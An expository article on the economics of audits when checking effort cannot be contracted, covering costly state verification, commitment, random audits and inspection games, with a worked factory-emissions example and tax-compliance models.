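# Audits when the auditor's checking effort cannot be written into a contract

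## What is being audited, and why can the checking not be written into a contract?

In an audit, someone checks a report that another person wrote. Tax inspectors audit returns, accounting firms audit company accounts, accredited verifiers audit the emissions that factories declare, and outside evaluators have begun to audit what AI developers claim about the safety of their models. The writer of the report knows more than the people who rely on it, and finding out the truth takes time and money. Economists call models of this situation *costly state verification* models, and they go back to Robert Townsend's work in 1979.

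Much of that work assumes that whoever orders the audit can promise a certain amount of checking and will deliver it. In practice, outsiders can rarely see how hard an auditor checks. If no court can tell a careful audit from a careless one, a clause requiring care cannot be enforced, so the auditor needs their own reason to check.

Suppose a factory must report each year how much carbon dioxide it emits. The owner, who knows the true figure, is the *audited party*. The environmental authority, which sets the rules and relies on the report, is the *principal*. The *auditor* can find out whether the report is true by putting in effort. The factory's true emissions are the *state*. Emissions are measured in tonnes, but the simple models have only two states, good (within the limit) and bad (over it). A *misreport*, or false clean report, says the state is good when it is bad.

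Many of the models have only two players because the principal does the checking. Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, suggested reading them as a "three-person" story in which one person designs the contract and another later decides whether to investigate. The designer therefore has to give the investigator a motive. Read this way, the two-player results carry over fairly well to hired auditors, although somebody also has to pay the auditor.

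### What a contract can fix

The European Union audits factory emissions on a large scale, and its rules show which parts of an audit can be written into a contract. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires the verifier to visit the site at least once to assess the measuring devices, conduct interviews and gather evidence. Verifiers can skip the visit only under specific conditions. They must also be accredited and issue a verification report. An outsider can establish all of this afterwards, along with the fee and any fine, so a contract or a law can enforce it.

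The verifier must also work with professional scepticism and collect "sufficient" evidence, but these duties are harder to enforce. A gate log can prove that the verifier spent Tuesday at the plant, but not that they compared the meter with its calibration record instead of taking the manager's word for it. Even the threshold for a serious error rests partly on judgement. The European Union (2025) consolidation of the same regulation defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, and its definition of a *material* misstatement depends on the verifier's opinion.

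*Checking effort* is how likely the auditor is to try to find out whether a report is true, or how hard the auditor tries. It consists of attention, scepticism and persistence. This effort is *non-contractible*, meaning that no contract can enforce it, because no court or outsider can establish whether it took place.

### Why no court can enforce the checking

*Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz, 2005) gives two reasons for assuming that checking cannot be written into a contract. The first is that the value of a check may depend on scrutiny that nobody else can observe. The second, which Strausz finds more realistic, is that checks are often random. Checking every report in full is usually wasteful, so a sensible authority would check some at random, and a court would struggle to verify that the authority followed the promised odds.

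Suppose the authority promises to check each report with a probability of 30 per cent, and one factory's report goes unchecked. The factory's neighbours cannot prove that the authority broke its promise, since there was a 70 per cent chance of this even if it kept it. Over ten reports, an authority that kept its word would still check one or none about 15 per cent of the time. Over thousands of reports, a broken promise would be clear from the number of checks, but that number would not show how deep each check went, or whether the person making the draw steered it away from the difficult sites.

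Khalil raised both problems in 1991, and added that a principal who can save money by cutting audit effort will try to do so. Ordinary contracts largely fit this argument. An employer who hires a sales representative may later call customers to ask about the work, but the employment contract typically doesn't specify how likely such a call is. Strausz likewise observes that many contracts allow for checks without specifying how often they will happen.

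The assumption that checking cannot be contracted can be too strong. Khalil made an exception for long relationships in which the principal has a reputation to protect, and thought regulators were a likely case. Ahmadzadeh (2026) studies a regulator that inspects a firm's emissions technology in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*. He agrees that dealing with many firms may make a regulator keep its promises, but warns that this may require extra assumptions, such as the absence of economy-wide shocks. Political pressure can also make those promises harder to keep. Non-contractibility therefore seems best treated as a matter of degree. A tax authority that publishes audit counts for millions of returns can commit to checking more firmly than a single inspector at one plant.

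### Hard and soft evidence

The result of an audit can be observable even when the effort behind it is not. In Strausz's model, a principal can pay to find out whether an employee worked or shirked. Verification always detects shirking, and the result can be used as evidence in court. If the principal doesn't verify, the record always shows that the employee worked. A record of shirking therefore proves that someone checked, but a record of work does not, because it is the same whether the principal checked and found no shirking or never checked. Most of the difficulty in paying for audits comes from this asymmetry.

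A proven misreport is *hard evidence*, which outsiders can check. *Soft evidence* rests on the auditor's word. When pay depends on soft evidence, the person reporting it may distort it. Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, studied a contract based on a principal's unverifiable reports about an employee. In that setting, adding information that is imprecise but sensitive to effort can leave the best available contract unable to induce any effort, because the principal cannot commit to not being too tough.

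*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks the records available for auditing AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). At the bottom are logs that the agent writes about itself. Independent logging stops the agent from choosing what goes into its record, and signatures with outside witnesses stop the companies involved from altering that record later. Attestation, a technical proof of the record's origin, stops the provider from fabricating it. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets the lowest overall grade if the audit runs on the audited party's own model and uses self-reported logs. All of these mechanisms make the evidence about what the agent did more reliable, but they don't show how closely anyone read the record.

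### Laziness, dishonesty and incapacity

An auditor can fail for reasons unrelated to hidden effort. Besides an auditor who guesses out of laziness, Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (2005) lists one who takes a bribe and one who dislikes the consequences that the true figure would trigger.

To isolate the effort problem, modellers often assume that auditors report honestly what they find. In Gao, Lu and Yang's *Audit the Auditors* (2026), the auditor discovers a bad state with a probability equal to the effort spent, always reports the discovery, and issues a mistaken clean opinion only when the search has missed something. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, drop the assumption and let the auditor collude with the audited party. They find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can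 be totally useless, and that even very stiff sanctions on fraud do not make the audit worthwhile. Laziness and corruption need different remedies. A reward for findings gives a lazy auditor a reason to look, but a corrupt auditor can still sell the finding to the audited party, at a price that rises with the reward.

An auditor may also be honest and willing to check but lack the access, staff or skill to do it. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that does not know which of two types of inspector it faces. A constrained inspector audits only at a low fixed rate, while a functioning one can raise the rate by trying harder. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained. Under the model's conditions, after a long enough silence every firm that responds to incentives breaks the rules, even though any functioning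 inspector is by then trying as hard as possible. Stronger incentives for the inspector cannot then restore deterrence, because neither type can audit more often.

### Commitment

*Commitment* is the power to bind oneself in advance to a checking policy, even when following it is no longer in one's interest. Rasmusen contrasts a tax authority that decides case by case whether to audit with one that announces a random sample beforehand. Both may audit the same share of returns, but the second must carry out its costly audits even if every taxpayer has obeyed the law.

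Institutions can supply some of this power to commit. Before 2002, American audit firms relied heavily on peer reviewers, who used professional judgement after the event. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect them. Gao and colleagues treat the board as the case of commitment because it fixes procedures and resources before it observes a firm's conduct, though they grant that in practice both systems mix commitment with later judgement. Commitment can also be partial. Ahmadzadeh compares a regulator who can commit to emission standards with one who can commit to inspections, and finds that the results differ.

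Some papers that rely on commitment state exactly what they assume. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) studies a government that announces its audit probability before firms choose their production. Truthful reports are guaranteed only if the government can credibly commit to that probability, it can enforce and collect fines, and signed verification technology is available. The best policy under these conditions is the natural benchmark, and it comes before the harder case in which they do not all hold.

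### A running example

Suppose the factory is over its limit (the bad state) with probability q = 0.2. Only the owner knows the state; the authority and the auditor know just the odds. In the good state, the owner truthfully files a clean report. In the bad state, the owner can admit it, for a payoff of 0, or lie. An owner who lies gains G = 10 if nobody checks the report and loses F = 40 in total if the auditor checks it.

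The auditor decides whether to check after seeing the report. A bad report needs no check, since nobody in this example gains by confessing falsely. Checking a clean report costs the auditor c = 1 and always reveals the truth. If the check shows that the report was false, the auditor earns a *finding bonus* of b = 10.

| State and report | Auditor's choice | Owner's payoff | Auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
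| Bad state, honest bad report | nothing to check | 0 | 0 |
| Bad state, false clean report | no check | 10 | 0 |
| Bad state, false clean report | check | −40 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Good state, true clean report | no check | same with or without a check | 0 |
| Good state, true clean report | check | same with or without a check | −1 |

The bonus need not be cash. Khalil's principal collects a penalty from a cheat, and Strausz's saves the wage of an employee who shirked. In Gao and colleagues' model, the auditor earns nothing for a finding but suffers a loss if someone else later exposes a mistaken clean opinion, so the benefit of checking is avoiding that loss. Lukyanov's single-period payoffs resemble those in the table, but an audit can miss a violation, so a clean audit does not establish compliance. An undetected violation also hurts the inspector.

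The two unknowns are m, the probability that the owner lies in the bad state, and e, the probability that the auditor checks a clean report. An e of 0.5 can describe an auditor who fully checks each clean report with probability 0.5, or one who checks every clean report less thoroughly, at half the cost and with half the chance of catching a lie.

### Beliefs and equilibrium

An auditor without commitment decides on the strength of a *belief*: how likely is this particular clean report to be false? Clean reports come from good states, with probability 1 − q, and from lies in bad states, with probability qm. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence, the share of clean reports that are false is

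qm / (qm + 1 − q).

If owners always lie in the bad state, the share is 0.2, the same as the original probability, because the report then carries no information. If they lie half the time, it is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11 per cent. If they never lie, it is zero. The auditor cannot observe m and has to guess it, just as the owner has to guess e.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, and each side's conjecture about the other is correct. Game theorists use the term *inspection game* for a game in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to spend effort checking. The solution often involves *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses the odds of each action. A player is willing to randomise between two actions only if both give the same expected payoff. In a *mixed equilibrium*, then, the owner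 lies at a rate that leaves the auditor indifferent about checking, and the auditor checks at a rate that leaves the owner indifferent about lying.

Rasmusen argues that players' actions only have to look random to the other side, so factory owners need not toss coins over their emissions reports. A value of m = 0.5 could equally describe a thousand factories over the limit, half of which always lie while the other half never do. He is more troubled by the objection that an indifferent player has no positive reason to choose exactly the odds that sustain the equilibrium, and that a small drift by one side would change what the other side wants to do. John Harsanyi worked out one reply in 1973, which is that players differ in ways their opponents cannot see, so each has a definite preference and only the mixture across the population looks random.

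## What would the best audit policy be if checking could be promised?

An authority that can fully commit to an audit policy still has to decide which reports to check, how often, and what to do with a liar. Checking every report would stop the lying, but most of the money would go on checking reports that would have been true anyway.

The principal can simplify the search for a cheaper policy by ignoring policies that lead people to lie. Border and Sobel (1987) prove this in *Samurai Accountant* for a principal who collects money from people whose wealth it cannot see. If a policy leads people with a wealth of 100 to claim 60, the principal can write a new policy that treats an honest report of 100 exactly as the old one treated their claim of 60. They then have no reason to lie, and everyone ends up with the same amount as before. Game theorists call this result the *revelation principle*.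 It relies on commitment, because the principal has to treat people leniently after they have admitted to being rich.

### Debt as an audit policy

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, developed the first costly state verification model to try to explain why real contracts are so simple. Bonds pay a fixed sum unless the borrower goes bankrupt, and many insurance policies ignore small losses, although standard theory suggested that payments should vary with every outcome. In the model, one person has an uncertain income that another can learn only through a costly audit. Before the income is known, they agree which incomes will lead to an audit and how much changes hands in each case.

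The payment must be the same for every income that isn't audited, because otherwise the borrower would always claim the one with the lowest payment. Borrowers must also pay less in total when they ask for an audit than when they don't, or they would never ask. Under these constraints, and some conditions on costs and attitudes to risk, Townsend showed that the best contract audits only incomes below a cutoff. This contract is a bond. The borrower pays a fixed sum when income is high, and defaults and is audited when income is low. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, also found that a standard debt contract is optimal, and that whenever costly bankruptcy is possible, firms invest less than they would with full information.

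For example, suppose a lender puts 70 into a project that will return 40, 100 or 160 with equal probability. Only the borrower sees the return, a check costs the lender 10, and the lender wants to get 70 back on average after paying for checks. Without checks, the lender could never collect more than 40, since the borrower would always claim to have only that much. A debt contract sets the repayment at 90. If the borrower claims to have 40, the lender checks and takes the whole return. The lender receives 90 in two cases out of three and 40 − 10 = 30 in the other, which averages 70. The borrower keeps 0, 10 or 70, which averages 26.67.

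If the lender took a share of the return instead, a borrower with 160 could pay less by reporting either 100 or 40. The lender would have to check both reports, at an average cost of 6.67 per loan instead of 3.33. To end up with 70 after this cost, the lender would need about 77 per cent of the return, leaving the borrower with 23.33.

Villamil (2005) sketches the general argument in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*. A contract that takes less than everything from a defaulting borrower needs a higher fixed repayment to earn the lender the same amount on average. More borrowers then fall short of that repayment, so the lender has to check more often.

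### Random checks and rewards for honesty

The lender in this example doesn't need to check every report of 40. A borrower with 100 keeps 10 by repaying honestly. If the same borrower claims to have 40, they keep 60 if the lender doesn't check and nothing if it does, assuming the lender can seize everything from a liar. If the lender checks with a probability of five in six, the liar keeps 10 on average, the same as by repaying honestly, so the lender can skip one check in six. A borrower with 160 has even less reason to lie.

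Townsend proved, in a case with two possible incomes, that checking at random can beat checking with certainty, and he called this a major criticism of his own scheme. Villamil points out that contracts with random checks don't look like debt, because in most cases the payments vary with the borrower's income. Costly verification therefore explains ordinary loans only if something rules out random checks.

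Border and Sobel worked out what the best random audit policy looks like for a principal who wants to raise revenue and can take no more than a person owns. In their example, there are three levels of wealth, each audit costs 1, and anyone caught lying loses everything.

| Reported wealth | Share of people | Payment with the report | Chance of an audit | Payment if the audit confirms the report |
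|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0% | no audit |

People with a wealth of 2 hand over all of it and get it all back if an audit confirms their report. The principal audits 20 per cent of these reports, so these people pay 1.6 on average and hope to be audited. Richer people have less reason to claim a wealth of 2 under this refund scheme than they would under a flat charge of 1.6. With the flat charge, someone with a wealth of 3 who claimed to have 2 would keep 1.4 if not audited, compared with 0.8 for being honest. The principal would have to audit about 43 per cent of these reports, rather than 20 per cent, to deter that lie.

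In Border and Sobel's general results, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the principal never audits the highest report. Honest people are never worse off after an audit, even if they dislike risk, although a full refund is then usually too extreme. This result is less secure if audits can be inaccurate or if some people would tell the truth under any policy. Border and Sobel also had to cap the rewards. Larger rewards would let the principal audit the middle group even less often, but at some point people would stop believing the principal would pay them.

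In more recent tax models, the authority also audits low reports. In *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), it audits firms that report profits below a cutoff, and firms with profits above the cutoff all report the cutoff amount. These firms understate their profits but aren't caught, because the authority has promised not to audit reports at the cutoff. By the logic of the revelation principle, the authority could let them report honestly and charge them the same tax.

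### The largest fine and the fewest checks

Someone deciding whether to lie compares the gain from lying with the penalty multiplied by the chance of a check, so a larger penalty can replace some of the checks. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a version of this for people who apply for benefits or credit. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve the chance of an audit without changing what any applicant wants to report.

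A larger fine costs nothing as long as everyone is honest, because nobody pays it. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) uses this argument to justify the harshest available penalty. The resulting advice, called the *maximum punishment principle*, is to set the largest feasible fine and check only as often as needed to keep people honest at that fine. This advice can fail if the auditor cannot promise to check.

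According to Border and Sobel, economists often associate the idea of large but rare penalties with work on crime prevention by Gary Becker in 1968 and George Stigler in 1970. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studies audits by a regulator that sets a firm's prices without knowing its costs. Under the best policy, the regulator audits the firm when it reports high costs, and orders a refund to consumers if its actual costs turn out lower than the report suggested. In one important case, Baron and Besanko found that the regulator can set the initial price without considering the audit, although the decision to audit still depends on the price.

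Taken to its limit, the maximum punishment principle implies ruinous fines and almost no checks. Townsend suggested that with a severe enough punishment, the chance of a check could be as close to zero as the parties liked, although at exactly zero nothing would deter lying. In practice, people can't pay more than they own, and Border and Sobel note that courts and constitutions also restrict what a principal may do to a liar. These limits determine how many checks the principal still needs.

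### Deciding without payments

Fines and refunds are not always available. A dean with one post to give to a university department usually can't fine departments that exaggerate how well they would use it. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) ask what the dean should do if every department wants the post and the only tool is a costly check that reveals the truth.

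Suppose the post is worth between 0 and 1 in each department, and a check costs 0.2. The dean could always check the department with the highest claim and give it the post if the claim is true. This keeps everyone honest, but sometimes the check costs more than the post is worth. The dean would do better to skip the check when all the claims are below 0.2 and give the post to some department anyway, since it has some value everywhere.

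The dean can save more by choosing that department in advance. If the chosen department gets the post whenever all the others claim less than 0.2, its own claim doesn't matter in those cases, so the dean has no reason to check it even if it claims 0.9.

The *favoured-agent rule* generalises this. The dean picks a favoured department and a threshold, then subtracts the cost of checking each department from its claim to get a net claim. If every other department's net claim is below the threshold, the favoured department gets the post without a check. Otherwise, the dean checks the department with the highest net claim and gives it the post if the claim is true. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that if the departments' values are independent and checks never err, every optimal policy is essentially a rule of this kind or a random choice among the best such rules. A department is more likely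 to be favoured if it is expensive to check, or if its value tends to be high or predictable.

Erlanson and Kleiner find a similar way to reduce checking in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a merger. The principal discounts each detailed claim by the cost of checking it, works out what the decision would be, and checks only the claims that could change that decision.

The principal may also be able to make lying less profitable. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) compares ways to divide an estate among people whose claims may be high or low. Giving everyone the same amount, up to their claim, minimizes the gain from exaggerating, so it needs fewer audits than dividing the estate in proportion to the claims.

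In other cases the two sides partly agree. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, consider a manager who knows how much a project needs but wants to spend somewhat more than headquarters would. Under a *threshold with an escape clause*, the manager can spend freely up to a limit, or ask for an audit and receive the amount the audit shows to be right. Many countries' budget rules work similarly. Germany's lets the government exceed its deficit limit in natural disasters and other emergencies if parliament approves.

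Halac and Yared prove that this rule is optimal when audits are cheap enough. Auditing large requests gets the budget right for the projects that need the most money, and stops managers with smaller projects from asking for as much. Headquarters audits high requests while Townsend's lender audits low reports, but both check the reports a liar would choose.

When audits are more expensive, headquarters may do better by auditing only medium-sized requests. To get the managers who make these requests to accept an audit, it has to promise budgets that it would later want to change, including too much money for some larger projects that it doesn't audit. If it can't commit to such budgets, the escape clause is optimal whenever audits are worth using.

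### Audit policies for many applicants

A welfare office or a bank may have thousands of applicants and dozens of possible reports, and needs a practical way to calculate how often to audit each report. In the model by Das and colleagues, the principal announces an audit probability for every possible report, and the applicants then respond as suits them best. If several responses are equally good for the applicants, the principal plans for the one that is worst for it. Das and colleagues assume that audits always expose a lie and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment the liar sought.

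Das and colleagues' algorithm finds a policy as close to the best as the principal likes, in time that grows with the square of the number of possible reports. The policy may tolerate some lying, with everyone below a certain level making the same inflated claim. The revelation principle doesn't rule this out here, because the principal can't change the payment for each report. They also show that the principal gains nothing by adjusting the audit odds to the reports it receives, provided that audits are limited by cost rather than a fixed budget and that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

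An exactly optimal policy may not exist. In one example, a low applicant gets 1 for an honest report and 2 for a false one, but loses 4 if the false report is audited. At an audit probability of 25 per cent, the two reports are equally attractive. If all the low applicants then lie, the principal's payoff is 0.25, while at a probability just above 25 per cent everyone is honest and the payoff is almost 1.875. The principal is therefore safer promising slightly more checking than the calculation requires.

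*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. It requires that honesty is a best choice whatever the other students do, and that no honest student gets less than their true score. There is also a lowest grade the teacher can give.

The solution uses a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, everyone who reports less than 0.5 receives 0.5 without a retest. The teacher retests students who report higher scores, with a probability that rises with the reported score, and a student caught lying gets the lowest grade. If that grade is 0, the teacher retests 37.5 per cent of the students who report 0.8. A liar who reports 0.8 can then expect an average grade of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as the guaranteed grade.

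A higher cutoff means fewer retests but more generous grades for weak students. Meir and colleagues prove that when retests are perfectly accurate, no policy that meets their requirements can improve on this trade-off, whatever the distribution of scores. For noisy retests, they offer truthful methods that do well but may not be optimal.

### The running example with a promise

In the emissions example, an owner over the limit gets 0 by admitting it. If the authority checks a clean report with probability e, a lie is worth

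10(1 − e) − 40e = 10 − 50e,

which is zero when e = 0.2. A promise to check 20 per cent of clean reports therefore makes honesty an optimal choice, and a promise to check slightly more makes it the only one. In general, the required share is G / (G + F), where G is the gain from an undetected lie and F the loss from a detected one. Raising F from 40 to 90 would halve the checking to 10 per cent, as the maximum punishment principle suggests.

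With 1,000 such factories, about 200 are over the limit, and all admit it. The other 800 file clean reports, and the authority has 160 of these checked at a cost of 1 each. That is an average of 0.16 checks per report filed, and none of the checks finds a false report. Checking every clean report would cost five times as much and would not change what the factories report.

Once the reports arrive, the authority has a reason to break its promise. If everyone believed the promise, the authority already knows that all 1,000 reports are true. It could cancel the 160 checks and save their whole cost without changing any report. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* requires audits to be enforceable commitments for this reason.

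Border and Sobel's principal has even more reason to back out, because it would also have to refund the honest people it audited. Border and Sobel illustrate the problem with bandits who demand tribute from a village and would always rather keep what they find. The bandits might make their promises believable by swearing oaths to a vengeful god that everyone fears, or by setting up a bureaucracy whose officials gain from following the rules. An emissions authority without such a device has to pay 160 each year for checks it expects to find nothing, and outsiders can hardly tell whether the checks were done properly.

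## Why does honest reporting remove the reason to check, and how much lying remains?

An auditor who is free to skip checks decides whether to check each clean report after it arrives, by comparing the cost of checking with the chance of earning a finding bonus. Factory owners can anticipate that decision when they write their reports, which is enough to rule out full honesty in the emissions example.

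### Why full honesty cannot last

Suppose all the owners report honestly and the auditor believes they do. Every clean report is then true, so a check would cost the auditor 1 with no chance of earning the bonus of 10. The auditor therefore stops checking. Once nobody checks, an owner over the limit gains 10 from a false clean report and nothing from an honest one, so the owner lies.

Universal lying doesn't last either. If every owner over the limit files a clean report, one clean report in five is false. A check then earns 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average and costs 1, so the auditor checks them all. Every liar then loses 40 and would do better to tell the truth, but if every owner is honest, the auditor again has no reason to check.

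Raising the auditor's bonus or the fine for lying does not solve this problem. The auditor cannot earn a bonus for finding a lie if every report is true, and owners have no reason to fear a fine if nobody checks. This holds as long as the auditor gains only from findings, nobody can bind the auditor to check, and owners lie when it is profitable.

### How much lying and checking remain

The game still has a mixed equilibrium. Rasmusen finds such equilibria with what he calls the payoff-equating method, which sets the payoffs of each side's two options equal and solves for the probability of each of the other side's options.

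For the owner, lying and honesty pay the same at the checking rate already worked out for the authority's promise:

e = G / (G + F) = 10/50 = 0.2.

For the auditor, skipping a check pays 0. A check costs c and earns b if the report is false, so the two options are equal when the share of false reports among clean ones is c/b. Putting in the formula for that share,

qm / (qm + 1 − q) = c/b.

Multiplying out gives qm(b − c) = c(1 − q), and therefore

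m = (1 − q)c / (q(b − c)) = 0.8 / 1.8 = 4/9.

Owners over the limit lie about 44 per cent of the time, and the auditor checks one clean report in five. Out of 1,000 factories, 200 are over the limit. About 111 of their owners admit it and 89 lie. The auditor receives 889 clean reports, one in ten of them false, and checks 178. These checks expose 18 lies. The other 71 go undetected, which is 7.1 per cent of all factories.

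An authority that could commit itself would need only 160 checks to prevent all 89 lies. Without commitment, there is more checking as well as more lying, because the false clean reports add to the number of reports from which the auditor selects. On average, owners do equally well by lying or reporting honestly, and the auditor's bonuses just cover the cost of the checks. The loss falls on the authority, which has to fund the bonuses, and on everyone who relies on the reports.

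In equilibrium, the share of clean reports that are false is c/b, regardless of how many factories are over the limit. If half of them were, their owners would lie only one time in nine, and one clean report in ten would still be false. A reader can therefore judge how reliable a clean report is from the cost of a check and the reward for a finding, without knowing how common violations are.

### When nobody checks

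This equilibrium exists only if m is at most 1, which requires q to be at least c/b. In the example, this means at least 10 per cent of factories must be over the limit.

Suppose only 5 per cent are. Even if all 50 of these owners lie, a check has a 5 per cent chance of earning 10, so it earns 0.5 on average and costs 1. The auditor therefore does not check, and the owners have no reason to stop lying. All 1,000 factories file clean reports, so the reports carry no information.

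The authority would have to raise the bonus above c/q, or 20, to get any checking here. For a violation that occurs in one factory out of 1,000, the bonus would have to exceed 1,000 times the cost of a check. Rewards for findings therefore guard poorly against rare problems, even serious ones, unless the reward is larger for rarer problems.

### Checking with more or less effort

So far, a check that is twice as likely to expose a lie costs twice as much. In practice, the first hour with the factory's records may be cheap and productive, while the last few percentage points of certainty are expensive. Let e now be the probability that the auditor detects a lie in a clean report, and let C(e) be the cost of achieving it, which rises ever more steeply. If the auditor believes that a share μ of clean reports is false, the expected payoff from each one is

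μbe − C(e).

The best effort satisfies the first-order condition

C′(e) = μb,

where C′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. The auditor keeps working until the next bit of effort costs as much as it is expected to earn. If everyone is honest, μ is zero and so is the effort, as before.

The owners are still indifferent only at e = 0.2, so the lying rate has to make 0.2 the auditor's best choice. If the cost is 2.5e², for instance, C′(e) is 5e, which equals 1 at e = 0.2. Then 1/10 of clean reports must be false, and m is again 4/9.

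However, when violations are too rare to sustain the mixed equilibrium, the auditor still makes some effort if the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. If 5 per cent of factories are over the limit, the owners of those factories all lie and the auditor catches 10 per cent of them. The lying rate also now depends on the fine, which matters for a dispute described below.

Owners can also put effort into hiding the truth. Distefano and Reito (2025), in *Catch Laffer If You Can*, model tax evasion as a contest in which the chance of detection depends on both sides' efforts. A tax agency that makes some effort can still miss undeclared income that the taxpayer has not tried to conceal.

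### From weapons inspections to tax returns

The early inspection games came from arms control, and the inspector in them could not shirk. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or earth tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. The difficulty is that the other side may tamper with the population the inspector samples.

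Suppose the inspector can examine two tremors out of ten. If the inspector always picks the first two, a country that wants to test a bomb will wait for the third. If the inspector draws two at random before the period begins and keeps the draw secret, a test has a 20 per cent chance of detection whenever it happens. The random draw helps because it makes the inspector unpredictable. The treaty fixes the number of inspections, so the inspector has to decide where to look but not whether looking is worth the money.

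According to the survey *Inspection games in arms control*, researchers later turned to material accountancy and brought statistical decision theory into their models. Material accountancy compares declared stocks of nuclear material with measured ones, much as an auditor compares a company's books with the goods in its warehouse. From 1985, research focused on treaties covering missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

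In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, choose whether to audit. Earlier economists had mostly treated the chance of an audit as a fixed number to which taxpayers respond. Two of the three had previously modelled an IRS that announces an audit policy and sticks to it. In the new model they ruled out such announcements as "empty threats", because the IRS would want to abandon the announced policy once the returns had arrived.

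Taxpayers in the model have either a high or a low income. Those with a high income may claim a low one, and the IRS then decides whether to audit the low reports. It aims to maximise revenue after audit costs, so its finding bonus is the unpaid tax plus the fine. As in the emissions example, the solution takes one of two forms. Either some people lie and the IRS audits some low reports, or everyone willing to lie does so and the IRS audits nobody.

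Surprisingly, the IRS does more audits when audits become more expensive. Evasion has to rise until an audit is worth its higher cost, while the chance that any given low report is audited stays the same. More low reports therefore lead to more audits. A higher tax on high incomes makes evasion more tempting, but it reduces evasion because it also increases the revenue from an audit.

### Taxpayers who are honest by habit

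Officials at the time worried less about such calculations than about morals. Estimates put unreported income in the United States at 10 to 15 per cent of total taxable income, and Reinganum and Wilde observed in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* that many people blamed eroding ethics. Graetz and colleagues therefore divided taxpayers into *strategic* ones, who lie when it pays, and *habitual compliers*, who report correctly without weighing the odds.

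They found that the division does not change the total amount of evasion, as long as enough people are strategic. In the emissions example, this is because an auditor is willing to check only if about 89 of the 1,000 factories are lying. If all 200 owners over the limit are strategic, each lies with a probability of 44 per cent. If half of them are honest by habit, the other 100 each lie with a probability of 89 per cent, and the total is the same. An ethics campaign that made half the owners honest would therefore not change the number of lies or the number of checks.

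Habit does begin to matter once the share of strategic owners is low enough. If only 60 of the 200 are willing to lie and all of them do, just 7 per cent of clean reports are false, which is too few to make checking worthwhile. The auditor stops checking, and all 60 lies succeed. This is slightly better for the authority than the earlier 71 undetected lies, and each additional honest owner now reduces the number by one.

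Graetz and colleagues called this result provocative and warned against basing policy on it. They noted that it may not hold if a rise in the number of strategic taxpayers exhausts the audit budget.

### The paradox of penalties

The formula for m contains the auditor's cost and bonus, but not the owner's gain from lying, G, or loss from detection, F. G and F affect only how often the auditor checks, so a larger fine does not change the lying rate.

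Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, based his criticism of the economics of crime on this point. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because the weather doesn't respond to the decision, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who do respond. Treating such an opponent like the weather is a mistake Tsebelis called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he saw a footprint.

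In the game in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990), the police prefer to enforce the speed limit only if drivers break it, and drivers prefer to speed only if the police do not enforce it. In equilibrium, a higher fine leaves the frequency of speeding unchanged and makes the police enforce the limit less often. Paying people more for obeying the law has the same effect. Tsebelis therefore argued against both usual remedies for crime, better social conditions and harsher punishment. He thought the same logic applied to regulated firms and supervised employees, and concluded that reducing violations requires changing the monitor's payoffs.

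The table applies this to 1,000 factories, starting from the original example and changing one number at a time.

| Change | Clean reports checked | Owners over the limit who lie | Checks | Undetected lies, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 44% | 178 | 7.1% |
| Loss from detection F rises from 40 to 90 | 10% | 44% | 89 | 8.0% |
| Finding bonus b rises from 10 to 20 | 20% | 21% | 168 | 3.4% |
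| Cost of a check c rises from 1 to 1.5 | 20% | 71% | 188 | 11.3% |

The larger fine leaves people who rely on the reports slightly worse off, because owners lie as often as before and the auditor catches fewer of them. It saves money, since it halves the number of checks. Doubling the bonus, by contrast, more than halves the lying.

A higher fine can stop lying for a while before its long-run effect appears. If the auditor is still checking 20 per cent of clean reports when F goes up to 90, a lie is worth 10 × 0.8 − 90 × 0.2 = −10, and every owner becomes honest. The auditor then finds no lies and checks less, and lying returns when the checking rate falls below 10 per cent. Tsebelis accepted that penalties work in this short run, which could last for years if auditors are slow to notice that their checks find nothing.

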